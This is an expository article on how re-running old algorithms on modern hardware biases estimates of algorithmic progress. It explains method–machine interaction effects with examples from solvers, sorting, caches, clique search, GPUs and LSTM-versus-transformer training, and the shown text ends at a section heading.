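# Bias from benchmarking historical algorithms on modern hardware

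## What re-running an old method measures, and where the bias enters

Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the resources needed to reach a fixed result, counting only the part due to better methods rather than better machines. To measure it, researchers often re-run a historical method, using its original code or a new implementation. They run it today on the same computer as a current method and compare the resources each one uses. This gives a retrospective estimate of past progress.

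Estimates of this kind can be biased. The designers of an old method tuned it for its native hardware, meaning the processors, memory and budgets they had, and a modern machine differs from that hardware in more than speed. If the old method runs poorly on the modern machine compared with its newer rival, the re-run exaggerates how much better the new method would have been at the time. The re-run can also understate progress, because some old methods suit modern machines well and researchers sometimes improve a method unintentionally when they re-implement it.

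### Why researchers re-run old methods

Programs and computers improve at the same time, so when a problem that took a day to solve twenty years ago now takes a minute, the elapsed time alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, asked how much of the progress in solving linear programs (finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints) came from algorithms, and how much from hardware and compilers. They quote Bixby and his co-authors, who had earlier attributed a thousandfold speedup to machines and another thousandfold to algorithms between 1987 and 2001. The combined millionfold speedup would reduce a year of computing to about 30 seconds.

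Old running times alone are not enough to make such a split. A time reported in 1990 measures a 1990 program on a 1990 computer, so comparing it with a 2020 time gives only the total change.

In AI, the split affects who can build what, and when. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains why. If the computation needed for a given capability falls quickly, smaller developers can soon afford what only the richest laboratory could before, without any new chips. Many forecasts depend on how fast this requirement falls, but the post's estimate has a very wide range. Its author guesses that the computation needed for training falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and suspects that much of the fall comes from better data and not from algorithms in the narrow sense.

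In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-ran well-known image classifiers, mostly using existing re-implementations. This produced their widely quoted estimate that the arithmetic needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

### Counting the cost

Two methods rarely give equally good results, so a comparison needs a performance threshold, which is a fixed result, such as an error rate, that both must reach. Hernandez and Brown hold performance fixed and compare the compute needed to reach it, while most of the field does the reverse. They do this because a ratio of compute at a fixed score is easy to interpret, while a gain in score is not. Going from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99% is a much greater achievement than going from 89% to 94%, although each is a gain of five points.

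They set their threshold at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of it had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in the ImageNet test. The exact threshold matters a good deal. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data and needed the other 28 to gain the last 0.3 points, so a slightly lower threshold would have cut the old method's measured computation by almost a third. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the estimated pace of progress might vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a difficult one. Early models can reach an easy threshold with a bit more computation, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. At a hard threshold, an early model may need an impractical amount of computation,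 which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

Re-running a method usually measures how much arithmetic it needs or how long it takes. The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's format for fractions. Every processor has a peak rate, the number of FLOPs per second that its maker advertises, and real programs fall short of it. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on training language models on supercomputers, reports a test that ran only large matrix multiplications, which is about as favourable a job as possible. The best rate was 90% of peak on a processor of one supercomputer and 65% on a processor of another.

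Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a program achieves. Wall-clock time, the time that actually elapses, follows from it:

time = operations / (peak rate × utilisation)

*DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with less communication between processors, uses this form of the formula, summing the peak rate over all the processors in use. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the computer systems behind language models, gives the matching definition of utilisation, which is the model's own FLOPs per second as a fraction of the peak.

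Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model on 6,144 accelerators (processors built for large parallel numerical work, such as GPUs), each with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOPs per second. The model applies 23.4 billion parameters to each token, or fragment of text, and the first stage of training covered 23.8 trillion tokens. At the customary six operations per parameter per token, that stage required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. This would take 2.8 days at the peak rate, or roughly 15.5 days at the average utilisation of 18%. The run lasted 21.9 days, nearly eight times the estimate based on the peak rate. About 17 of those days went on steps that counted towards the final model, and failures, restarts and other uses of the cluster took up the rest.

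In the formula, the number of operations depends on the method, the peak rate depends on the machine, and utilisation depends on both. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) names memory bandwidth, network latency and software overhead as what keeps processors below their peak rate, and cites utilisation of 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, a language model trained on an earlier generation of accelerators. How much each factor lowers utilisation depends on what the program does and how it does it. Reflection's engineers replaced one small routine with another that left more of the processor free for communication, and every training step took 10% less time with the same model and machine.

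Counting FLOPs avoids this problem because the same computation contains the same arithmetic on any hardware. Studies of neural networks therefore tend to report a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better training method reduces the compute needed to match an older method's performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. The gain is written as a function because it can change with the compute budget.

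But FLOP counts leave out real improvements. Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, which shortens the wall-clock time of language models without changing the FLOP count. Hernandez and Brown also exclude gains from higher utilisation, better GPU routines and lower-precision arithmetic. Such omissions can be large. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the FLOPs needed to reach one ImageNet target fell tenfold, while entrants in a public contest on the same target cut the dollar cost by a factor of 184 over a shorter period. Part of the difference comes from faster chips and cheaper cloud computing, and part from better utilisation.

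### Four runs

Write T(method, machine) for the cost of reaching the threshold, with the method first and the machine second. One old method, one new method, one old machine and one new machine allow four runs. The hours in this table are invented:

| | Old machine | New machine | Speedup from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 hours | 10 hours | 10× |
| New method | 50 hours | 1 hour | 50× |
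| Gain from the method | 2× | 10× | |

The algorithmic gain on the old machine is

T(old, old) / T(new, old) = 100 / 50 = 2

and on the new machine it is

T(old, new) / T(new, new) = 10 / 1 = 10.

The two estimates of improvement differ by a factor of five, even though the methods and the threshold are the same. If the methods are twenty years apart, one estimate implies an improvement of 3.5% a year and the other 12% a year.

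The five turns up again in the right-hand column. Moving to the new machine speeds up the old method 10 times and the new method 50 times, and 50 / 10 is also 5. This is no accident of the numbers. Divide the gain on the new machine by the gain on the old one, rearrange, and the result is the new method's hardware speedup divided by the old method's:

[T(old, new) / T(new, new)] / [T(old, old) / T(new, old)] = [T(new, old) / T(new, new)] / [T(old, old) / T(old, new)]

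Both sides contain the same four running times, multiplied and divided in a different order. Both equal the interaction, the factor by which the new method gains more from the new machine than the old method does. The interaction is 1 exactly when the new machine speeds up both methods by the same factor. Anyone who re-runs an old method on a modern computer to estimate how much faster the new method would be on the old machine is assuming an interaction of 1, usually without saying so.

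The time formula shows where an interaction can come from. Suppose each method performs the same arithmetic on both machines. Put the formula into all four runs, and the operations cancel, and so do the peak rates. Only utilisation is left, here written U:

interaction = [U(new, new) / U(old, new)] / [U(new, old) / U(old, old)]

In words: the new method's lead in utilisation on the new machine, divided by its lead on the old machine. If the peak rate in the example rose fiftyfold, then the new method held its utilisation and the old method's dropped to a fifth of what it had been. Had the researcher counted FLOPs in place of hours, the interaction would have been 1 by construction. (This holds only while the arithmetic stays put. People with bigger machines choose bigger networks and harder thresholds, and then the compute-equivalent gain itself changes with the budget.)

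The interaction can also be below 1. Suppose the old method takes 100 hours on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while the new method takes 20 and 2. The new method is then five times as fast as the old one on the old machine but only twice as fast on the new machine, so the interaction is 0.4. This is likely when the new method saves arithmetic through clever bookkeeping and the old one relies on simple, regular sums that a modern accelerator runs very fast. In such cases, a modern re-run understates the speedup the new method gave on the old machine.

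None of this changes the total improvement, which in the first example is 100 / 1 = 100. Changing the machine first and then the method gives factors of 10 and 10, while changing the method first and then the machine gives 2 and 50. Hernandez and Brown observe that hardware gains and algorithmic gains multiply, which is true if both factors come from the same order of changes. Multiplying the algorithmic gain on the new machine (10) by the hardware speedup for the new method (50) gives 500, five times the correct total. Multiplying the algorithmic gain on the old machine (2) by the hardware speedup for the old method (10) gives 20, a fifth of the correct total. This mistake is easy to make when the two factors come from different publications.

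Koch and colleagues compared solvers on a modern desktop computer. The best from 2020 were roughly nine times as fast as the best from about 2001 on linear programs, and roughly 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. To measure the hardware gain, they timed a solver released in 2000 on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine, which ran it about 20 times as fast. Multiplying the software and hardware gains gives combined speedups of about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer ones.

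Those totals are less certain than they look. The hardware factor came from 33 linear programs and 16 network-flow problems, none of them mixed-integer, so the figure of 1,000 relies on a speedup measured on a different kind of problem. Among the linear programs, that speedup ranged from 16 to nearly 47. It also depends on how busy the modern machine is, since performance on the network-flow problems halved when the experimenters kept its other cores busy. One of the four runs is missing because current solvers do not run on the old 32-bit computers, so it is unknown whether the ninefold gain would have been threefold or fifteenfold on the Pentium.

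Crossed experiments, which fill in all four cells, are rare. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran one in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, using programs that test whether a logical formula has a solution. They remark that advances in hardware and in algorithms "cannot be separated entirely", because programmers write for new hardware features and hardware designers look at what current algorithms need.

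There are good reasons to expect interactions other than 1. Koch and colleagues point out that a higher clock speed and faster memory help old code unchanged, while extra processor cores do almost nothing for it until somebody redesigns the algorithm. A new solver written for eight cores benefits from the extra cores as well. Selection also matters. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. If that happens often, the methods that people remember from any period, and later re-run, are disproportionately those that suited that period's machines. The same applies to the new methods they are compared with. The size of the interaction, and whether it is above or below 1, depends on the pair of methods and the pair of machines.

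### What the method was worth then, and what it is worth now

Both gains in the example are correct: the new method gives a twofold gain on the old machine and a tenfold gain on the new one. An engineer choosing a program for a modern computer should use the tenfold figure, while a historian who wants to know how much users in 1999 would have gained from better ideas alone should use the twofold figure.

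The bias comes from treating the speedup measured on one machine as the speedup on another. A researcher runs both methods on a modern machine, finds that the new one is ten times as fast, and writes that algorithms have improved tenfold in twenty years. A reader takes this to mean that users twenty years ago could have had their results ten times as fast with today's method, when on their machines it would have been only twice as fast. The error is a factor of five, which is exactly the interaction. The reverse error also occurs. An engineer with results only from the old machine would expect a twofold speedup on the modern one and pass up most of the tenfold speedup available.

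Forecasters are in a harder position because neither number is quite what they need. Suppose they want to know how fast algorithms would improve if machines stopped improving. The tenfold figure includes the benefit of adapting methods to a new machine, which would not exist without new machines, and this favors the twofold figure. But the twofold figure comes from running the new method on hardware it wasn't designed for, and a team that had worked on the old machine for twenty years would presumably have done better. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, separates the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He likewise notes that a comparison on the old machine understates progress to the extent that people stopped working on the old task. He expects the usual measures of software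 progress to fall between the two extremes, depending on the hardware used for the test.

Some readers will want a single number all the same. Erdil and Besiroglu faced this problem with three factors (algorithms, compute and data) in place of two. The credit that each factor gets depends on the order in which one swaps the old values for the new, so they averaged over every possible order, a technique from game theory that goes by the name of Shapley values. They did this for gains in accuracy. For ratios of cost, the natural counterpart is an average of logarithms, which amounts to a geometric mean. With a method and a machine there are only two orders:

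algorithmic share = √(2 × 10) ≈ 4.5

hardware share = √(10 × 50) ≈ 22.4

The two averages multiply to 100, the total gain. Averaging splits the interaction factor of 5 evenly, giving √5 to each side: 2 × √5 for the algorithm and 10 × √5 for the machine. This shares the credit fairly, but nobody would have seen a gain of 4.5 on either machine, so the figure helps neither the engineer nor the historian. Computing it also requires all four runs, and with those it is more informative to report three factors: 2 for the method on the old machine, 10 for the machine with the old method, and 5 for the interaction.

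### When the re-run improves the old method

So far we have assumed that the old/new run uses the original old method, but the version that is run often differs slightly. Hernandez and Brown believe that the AlexNet they trained started from better initial settings than the original did, which would make the old method seem to need less compute than it did and their estimate of progress too low. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations from their data because they found the reported results unreliable and worried that newer libraries and compilers might speed up an old method without anyone noticing.

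In the example, suppose a modern numerical library cuts the old method's time on the new machine from 10 hours to 5. The re-run then shows a fivefold gain, which is less than the tenfold gain over the original program on that machine but more than the twofold gain on the old machine. If modern components cut the time to 2 hours, the re-run matches the old machine's twofold gain, but only by coincidence. If they cut it to 1.5 hours, the re-run shows a gain of 1.5 times, so re-running an old method can understate past progress as well as exaggerate it.

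Whether using the modern library contaminates the result again depends on who is asking. The engineer choosing between the two methods today can install the library too, so the improved version is the real alternative and fivefold is the right figure. For the historian, the library is part of the progress under study, and including it in the re-run assigns that progress to the wrong decade.

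## How changes in processors alter which algorithm is faster

The interaction differs from 1 when a new machine speeds up some operations more than others, and processors have changed unevenly for decades. Arithmetic sped up faster than memory access. Caches appeared and grew, followed by vector units, low-precision arithmetic, multiple cores and GPUs. After each change, some programs were still designed to conserve a resource that had become plentiful.

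### Memory fell behind arithmetic

Early programmers counted instructions because executing them took most of the time. Today, fetching data often takes longer than working on it. To reduce this delay, a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small fast memory. When the data it needs is not there (a cache miss), it has to wait for main memory. LaMarca and Ladner's *The Influence of Caches on the Performance of Sorting* gives the delay from a miss as 6 processor cycles on the VAX-11/780, a computer of the late 1970s, and 120 on the AlphaServer 8400 of the mid-1990s.

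Changes in processors have hurt old methods that save instructions by jumping around in memory. Radix sort, for example, orders numbers digit by digit instead of comparing them, and its usual form dates from a 1954 master's thesis. LaMarca and Ladner ran it against three other methods on a DEC workstation with a two-megabyte cache, sorting up to 4,096,000 random integers. On large arrays, radix sort executed the fewest instructions. A quicksort they had tuned for the cache executed more than three times as many but ran 24% faster on the largest array, because radix sort had more than twice as many cache misses. On arrays small enough to fit in the cache, radix sort's running time followed its instruction count.

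Tuning advice can also become outdated. In 1978 Robert Sedgewick recommended that quicksort leave small pieces of the array unsorted and sort them all in one pass at the end, which saves instructions. On the DEC workstation, that last pass fetched the whole array from memory again, adding a quarter of a cache miss per key, and LaMarca and Ladner got slightly better performance by sorting each small piece immediately. Running Sedgewick's program unchanged on such a machine therefore understates how fast quicksort can be, because he would presumably have dropped this optimization there.

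### Multi-pivot quicksort

Quicksort picks one element as a pivot, moves smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other, and then repeats this within each side. With two pivots, each pass splits the array into three parts. *How Good is Multi-Pivot Quicksort?* (Aumüller, Dietzfelbinger and Klaue, 2015) traces the long neglect of this idea to two doctoral theses. In 1975 Sedgewick found that a two-pivot version needed more swaps than the classic one, and in 1991 Hennequin found that it saved too few comparisons to justify the more complicated procedure. In 2009 Yaroslavskiy released a two-pivot quicksort that was clearly faster than the one in Java 6, and Java 7 adopted it two years later.

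Kushagra, López-Ortiz and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Pivot Quicksort*, give formulas for comparisons, swaps and cache misses. For a million elements in random order, the leading terms come to these counts per element:

| Variant | Comparisons | Swaps | Elements scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pivot | 27.6 | 4.6 | 27.6 |
| One pivot, the median of three | 23.7 | 4.7 | 23.7 |
| Two pivots (Yaroslavskiy) | 26.2 | 8.3 | 22.1 |
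| Three pivots | 25.5 | 8.5 | 19.1 |

The last column counts every position that an index passes as it moves through the array. *Analysis of Pivot Sampling in Dual-Pivot Quicksort* (2014) uses this count to approximate memory delays. The older method, which takes the median of three elements as a single pivot, needs fewer comparisons and swaps than both newer methods and is worse only in the number of positions scanned. Yet Kushagra and colleagues found their three-pivot version about 7% faster than the median-of-three version.

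More pivots mean fewer scans because they leave smaller pieces. A one-pivot pass over n elements scans each of them once. A two-pivot pass scans them once and then goes over the leftmost third again, so it costs 4n/3, but the array needs fewer rounds of splitting. If a pass costs a × n and the k pivots are random elements, the whole sort costs about

a / (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k+1)) × n ln n.

The factor in front of n ln n is 1 / (1/2) = 2 for one pivot, (4/3) / (5/6) = 1.6 for two, and (3/2) / (13/12) ≈ 1.38 for three.

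The Java routines choose their pivots from small samples, which changes the numbers of comparisons and scans. *Why Is Dual-Pivot Quicksort Fast?* (Wild, 2015) reports that the one-pivot routine in Java 6 makes about 1.57 n ln n comparisons and the same number of scans. The two-pivot routine in Java 7 makes 1.70 n ln n comparisons (9% more) and 1.40 n ln n scans (11% fewer), and its measured speedup is roughly 10%. The two-pivot routine still looks worse if we count every machine instruction instead of comparisons alone.

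Wild's explanation is that scanning an element came to take longer relative to comparing two. In a long-running collection of benchmark results, processor speed grew by 46% a year over 25 years and memory bandwidth by 37%, so the ratio between them grew about fivefold. If a comparison takes one unit of time and scanning an element takes s units, the old routine takes 1.57 + 1.57s and the new two-pivot routine takes 1.70 + 1.40s, both in units of n ln n. The two are equally fast at s ≈ 0.8. If s rose fivefold from 0.5 to 2.5, the two-pivot routine would go from 2% slower to 5% faster. Those values of s are invented, but for any s in this model, the two-pivot routine can be at most 12% faster and take at most 9% longer.

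Wild concludes that the early researchers were right about the computers they had. This is plausible, but Wild inferred it from counts rather than by timing the algorithms on a computer from 1975. Sedgewick's two-pivot version also differed from Yaroslavskiy's. *Average Case Analysis of Java 7's Dual Pivot Quicksort* (2013), by Wild and Markus Nebel, shows that Sedgewick's way of partitioning the array was suboptimal. So part of the 2009 gain may come from a better partitioning method that would have helped in 1975 too.

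There is good evidence that memory traffic affects how fast quicksort runs on modern processors. Aumüller and colleagues timed versions with one to fifteen pivots on a desktop computer and found that four pivots were fastest and the classic one-pivot version was 11% slower. The one-pivot version had about 3.6 times as many misses in the second-level cache as the five-pivot version. But extra pivots also mean extra writes, so the researchers would expect no advantage from more pivots on a processor whose cache passes every write straight to memory.

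The compiler also affects which algorithm is faster. Kushagra and colleagues tested versions of quicksort on two computers at four levels of compiler optimisation. With optimisation off, three-pivot quicksort was fastest on both. At the two highest levels, the plain three-pivot version was still faster than the plain two-pivot one, but among the carefully tuned versions, two-pivot was faster.

Along with memory traffic, the time lost to mispredicted tests has changed. A modern processor predicts the outcome of each test in a program before the result is available, and it loses time whenever the prediction is wrong. In the timings by Aumüller and colleagues, a 127-pivot method that avoids such tests was by far the fastest. They report that Edelkamp and Weiß then reached a comparable speed with a single pivot by avoiding them too. Anyone who measured progress in sorting using the classic one-pivot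 code would therefore attribute to multiple pivots a gain that rewriting the one-pivot method could more than match.

### Caches, and the move from LINPACK to LAPACK

On a processor with a cache, the order of operations affects speed even when the number of operations stays the same. LINPACK, a library of linear-algebra routines from the 1970s, and LAPACK, its 1992 successor, both solve systems of equations by factorising a matrix into two triangular ones. LINPACK's routine finishes one column, then uses it to update every later column. This suited Fortran, which stores a matrix column by column. LAPACK finishes a block of columns, then visits each remaining column once to apply all of the block's updates.

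Take a matrix with 2,000 rows and columns and a cache of two megabytes. The matrix holds 4 million numbers of 8 bytes each, or 32 megabytes, so most of it has to stay in main memory. Factorising it takes about 2n³/3 FLOPs, or 5.3 billion. Working one column at a time, the processor reads and rewrites the whole unfinished part of the matrix at each of 2,000 steps, which adds up to another 2n³/3 numbers moved. With blocks of 50 columns, a block takes at most 0.8 megabytes and stays in the cache, and the unfinished part makes about 40 trips instead of 2,000. Leaving out row exchanges, the counts are:

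| | One column at a time | 50 columns at a time |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 5.3 billion | 5.3 billion |
| Numbers moved to or from memory | 5.3 billion | 0.12 billion |
| FLOPs per number moved | 1 | about 46 |

A FLOP count shows no progress between the two libraries. On a computer without a cache, wall-clock time would also show little, since both libraries would fetch every number from main memory. The reordering saves time only where memory is slow and a cache can hold a block.

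LaMarca and Ladner measured the effect of a similar reordering on mergesort, which merges short sorted runs into longer ones over many passes. Ordinary mergesort goes through the whole array on every pass. Their "tiled" version first sorts pieces that fit in the cache, then merges them. For the largest array, their formulas predict about 10 cache misses per key for the ordinary version and 3 for the tiled one. In simulation, tiling removed 66% of the misses, and on the workstation it made the program up to 55% faster with almost the same number of instructions. Avoiding seven misses per key would save 42 cycles per key on the VAX, where each miss takes 6 cycles, and 840 on the AlphaServer, where each takes 120.

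When the comparison was repeated on four other computers, the speedup from tiling varied a good deal, partly because of the operating system. Solaris and Digital Unix placed data in memory so that neighbouring pieces did not compete for the same part of the cache, while AIX and Linux appeared to do less to prevent this. The result of a re-run can therefore depend on how the operating system places data in memory, which is not part of either algorithm.

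Larger caches can also hide progress. On arrays that fitted in the workstation's cache, all the mergesorts performed alike. The largest array took up 33 megabytes, which is less than the cache of some current server processors. A researcher who re-runs the old test at its original size on such a processor may find hardly any gain from tiling, though the gain should return with a larger array.

### Vector units and wide words

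A vector unit applies one instruction to several numbers at once. Before such units were common, a good way to save time was to check whether an operation was necessary and skip it if not. On a vector unit, it is often faster to process the whole row, including the useless entries. The numbers have to be next to each other in memory and need the same operation, so linked lists and case-by-case shortcuts do badly, while some simple older methods that go through arrays in order do well.

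An ordinary processor can do something similar with single bits. Prefect and Prosser (2014), in *Empirical Algorithmics*, compared two programs for finding the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest set of points that are all directly linked to one another. MCSa stores sets of points as lists. BBMC runs the same search but stores each set as a string of bits, with one bit per point. To find the points that two sets share, BBMC combines their strings one word at a time, while MCSa loops over the points.

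On a server with Intel Xeon processors, BBMC was typically twice as fast, with ratios from 1.5 to 6.9 across 25 test problems. On a small computer with an Intel Atom processor, it was slower than MCSa on 18 of 21 problems. The total times for those 21 problems, with both programs in Java, fill in all four runs of a crossed experiment:

| | Atom | Xeon server | Speedup from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
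| MCSa | 4,202 s | 1,098 s | 3.8× |
| BBMC | 5,622 s | 539 s | 10.4× |
| Gain from BBMC | 0.75× | 2.0× | |

The interaction is 10.4 / 3.8 ≈ 2.7. The two computers differ more in type than in age, and two long problems account for most of the totals. Prefect and Prosser do not isolate the cause. One possible cause is word length, because Java stores its bit strings in 64-bit words and this Atom is a 32-bit processor.

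After both programs were rewritten in C++, BBMC was faster on every machine. By total time, it was 2.5 times as fast as MCSa on the Atom and 5.3 times as fast on the server. Changing the language reversed which program was faster on the Atom, but only reduced the interaction from 2.7 to about 2.2. Both programs make the same number of search steps, so counting steps would have shown no difference between them in any of these runs.

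### Rescaling old run times

Researchers who cannot run a rival's program sometimes convert its published times instead. For clique programs, they usually run a standard program, dfmax, on both computers and use the ratio of its times as the conversion factor. In *Exact Algorithms for Maximum Clique* (2012), Prosser pointed out that a paper on BBMC compared it with a rival in this way, without running the rival's code. This method assumes that every other clique program speeds up by the same factor as dfmax when moved from one computer to the other.

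Prefect and Prosser used three computers to test the assumption that dfmax times can be used to convert other programs' running times from one machine to another. Based on dfmax, a program should take 0.50 times as long on the Xeon server as on the Atom, and 0.41 times as long as on an older Xeon machine. For the Java programs, the measured ratios for the Atom were 0.26 with MCSa and 0.10 with BBMC. For the older Xeon, they were 0.12 with MCSa and 0.14 with BBMC.

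Errors of this size can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a researcher has timed MCSa on the server but has times for BBMC only from the Atom. Rescaling reduces BBMC's time from 5,622 seconds to 2,811, compared with 1,098 for MCSa, so BBMC appears to take 2.6 times as long. BBMC actually takes half as long as MCSa when both run on the server.

The predictions from dfmax may have been wrong partly because it is a C program and the others were in Java, so Prefect and Prosser tried Cliquer, a clique program also written in C. Cliquer's true factors were 0.26 for the Atom and 0.62 for the older Xeon, which meant that dfmax was wrong in opposite directions on the two machines. The dfmax prediction for the Atom was off by about 16% even for dfmax itself on a different set of problems.

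### Low-precision arithmetic

A 512-bit vector register holds eight numbers in the 64-bit format usual in scientific programs, or 32 in a 16-bit format. Accelerators widen the gap with circuits built for short formats. Designers of numerical methods used to minimise the number of operations and assume high precision. Operations are now fast for any method that tolerates coarse rounding. Neural networks can do most of their arithmetic in 16 bits, whereas an old solver that subtracts nearly equal numbers may lose every correct digit at that precision.

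The peak rates cancelled in the formula for the interaction because both methods had the same peak on each machine, but methods that use different precisions can have different peaks. If a new processor raises the 64-bit rate tenfold and the 16-bit rate a hundredfold, a method that moves to 16 bits gains ten times as much as one that cannot, even if each method's utilisation stays constant. A researcher who runs an old method in 64 bits because its original code did may therefore understate its speed, if the method would also work in 16 bits.

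### Many cores and GPUs

On a single core, a designer tries to keep the total work small and can let each step depend on the one before. With many cores, speed also depends on how much of the work can run independently. The old solvers that Koch and colleagues studied could make almost no use of extra cores, but some old methods divide well. Kushagra and colleagues split an array into four parts and sorted them on four cores. The one-, two- and three-pivot quicksorts all ran about three times as fast as on one core, so the change from one core to four had an interaction close to 1 for these methods.

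GPUs have thousands of simple arithmetic units that work best on large, uniform batches of work. This puts recurrent neural networks at a disadvantage because they process a sequence step by step, and it favours some simple first-order methods for linear programming.

*Beyond Speedups* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of 16 evolutionary algorithms on a 16-core processor and on a GPU. These algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by varying them and keeping the better ones. Each algorithm evaluated a million candidates, in populations of 128, on each device. The GPU made HypE 97 times as fast on average, but NSGA-III only 1.11 times as fast.

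HypE and NSGA-III both look for good compromises between conflicting goals. HypE spends most of its time on repeated numerical estimates that can be run in batches. NSGA-III sorts candidates into ranks and fills the next generation group by group, and the size of the groups changes every time. On one standard test problem, HypE took 608 seconds on the ordinary processor and NSGA-III took 79, but on the GPU HypE took 7 seconds and NSGA-III took 57.

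Someone measuring progress from HypE (2011) to NSGA-III (2014) would find the newer algorithm 7.7 times as fast on the ordinary processor but about 8 times slower on the modern GPU, an interaction of roughly 1/60. One weakness of the comparison is that both algorithms had to make the same number of evaluations, and neither had to reach a performance threshold. Yu and colleagues also ran both in a software framework built around batches, so a version of HypE written for ordinary processors might narrow the gap on that hardware.

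An algorithm can gain little speed from a GPU and still be among the fastest on it. Particle swarm optimisation, a method from 1995 with very simple update rules, ran only 2.9 times faster on average on the GPU, yet its GPU times were among the shortest because it was already fast on the ordinary processor. On one test function it took 36 seconds on the ordinary processor, while CMA-ES, which does much heavier matrix arithmetic, took 742. On the GPU they took 8 and 13 seconds, so CMA-ES went from taking about 20 times as long to about 1.6 times as long.

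Researchers in this field usually give each algorithm a fixed number of evaluations, which made sense when evaluations were slow. Yu and colleagues let some runs on the GPU continue past the usual limit of one million. On one 200-dimensional problem, two of the algorithms made much of their improvement after that point, so stopping there would have understated their performance. On another, one of the same two had already stopped improving by then.

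When runs were limited to 30 seconds instead of a fixed number of evaluations, nearly every algorithm evaluated more candidates on the GPU, but only some found better solutions. Several swarm methods evaluated many more candidates and improved little. Comparisons at equal time measure both how well an algorithm uses each candidate and how well it suits the machine, while comparisons at equal evaluations measure only the first.

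Small populations leave much of a GPU idle, and the population sizes in older studies reflect what ordinary processors could handle. Yu and colleagues tried populations from 16 to 8,192 and held the number of generations at 100. Larger populations helped particle swarm optimisation markedly and two genetic algorithms only modestly, and they made MOEA/D worse on one problem. Re-running an older algorithm at its original population size can therefore waste most of the GPU, but increasing the size tests a setting that the original designers could seldom run.

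## Old neural networks on current accelerators

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The best-known design is the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. Most language models now use the transformer, a design from 2017. LSTMs and transformers place very different demands on the modern GPUs used to compare them.

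### Why an LSTM leaves much of a GPU idle

At step t, an LSTM computes four sets of values, each of the form

activation(W xₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous step, and W, R and b hold learned numbers. During training the program has every input from the start, so it can multiply W by the inputs of many steps at once. It cannot do the same with R, because hₜ₋₁ does not exist until the previous step has finished.

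According to NVIDIA's *Recurrent Layers User's Guide*, each step multiplies a 4H × H matrix by an H × B matrix, where H is the size of the hidden state and B is the number of sequences in the batch. A sequence of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 of these multiplications, one after another. A small batch makes the second matrix very narrow, but the GPU's matrix circuits work on blocks of fixed size. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that pads a batch of 4 to the required 16, which wastes 75% of the recurrent arithmetic. It adds that large models rarely leave enough memory for a batch of 16 on each GPU.

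A transformer has no such chain during training. Within a layer, the result at one position does not depend on the result at the previous position, so the program can compute all positions together. With eight texts of 1,024 tokens each, the matrices are 8,192 columns wide.

A rough estimate shows how much this matters. Take one LSTM layer with a hidden size of 1,024 on a V100, an accelerator from 2017. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, its peak rate is 125 trillion FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and its main memory delivers about 900 gigabytes per second. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

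- It covers only the forward pass and only the multiplications by R.
- All numbers take 16 bits, and the GPU fetches the 8.4 megabytes of R from main memory at every step, along with the hidden states, and writes the results back.
- Arithmetic and data movement overlap perfectly, and the activation functions cost nothing.
- Each step adds a fixed 5 microseconds for starting the computation and synchronising. This is a round guess.

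| | Batch of 8 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per step | 67 million | 2,147 million |
| Arithmetic at the peak rate | 0.5 µs | 17.2 µs |
| Data movement | 9.4 µs | 12.2 µs |
| Total time per step | 14.4 µs | 22.2 µs |
| Utilisation | 4% | 77% |

The larger batch does 32 times the work in about 1.5 times the time, because the GPU fetches the same R in both cases. This is consistent with NVIDIA's advice that batches on a V100 should exceed 128 for arithmetic, rather than memory, to limit the speed.

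A layer that does the same arithmetic for all 1,024 steps at once, as a transformer's layers can, would need 0.55 milliseconds at the peak rate and a batch of 8. The LSTM would need 14.8 milliseconds, about 27 times as long. On an old processor that performs one operation at a time, with memory fast enough to keep up, the two would take equally long, so the interaction would be 27. At a batch of 256 it would be only 1.3, so the choice of batch size alone can create or remove most of the bias. However, using a larger batch to reduce the bias also changes how the network learns and usually requires new settings.

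The transformer's advantage also disappears when it generates text, because it too must produce one token at a time. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer's time per token grows with the length of the text, while a recurrent network's stays constant. A re-run that measured generation time could therefore favour the older design.

### How much depends on the code

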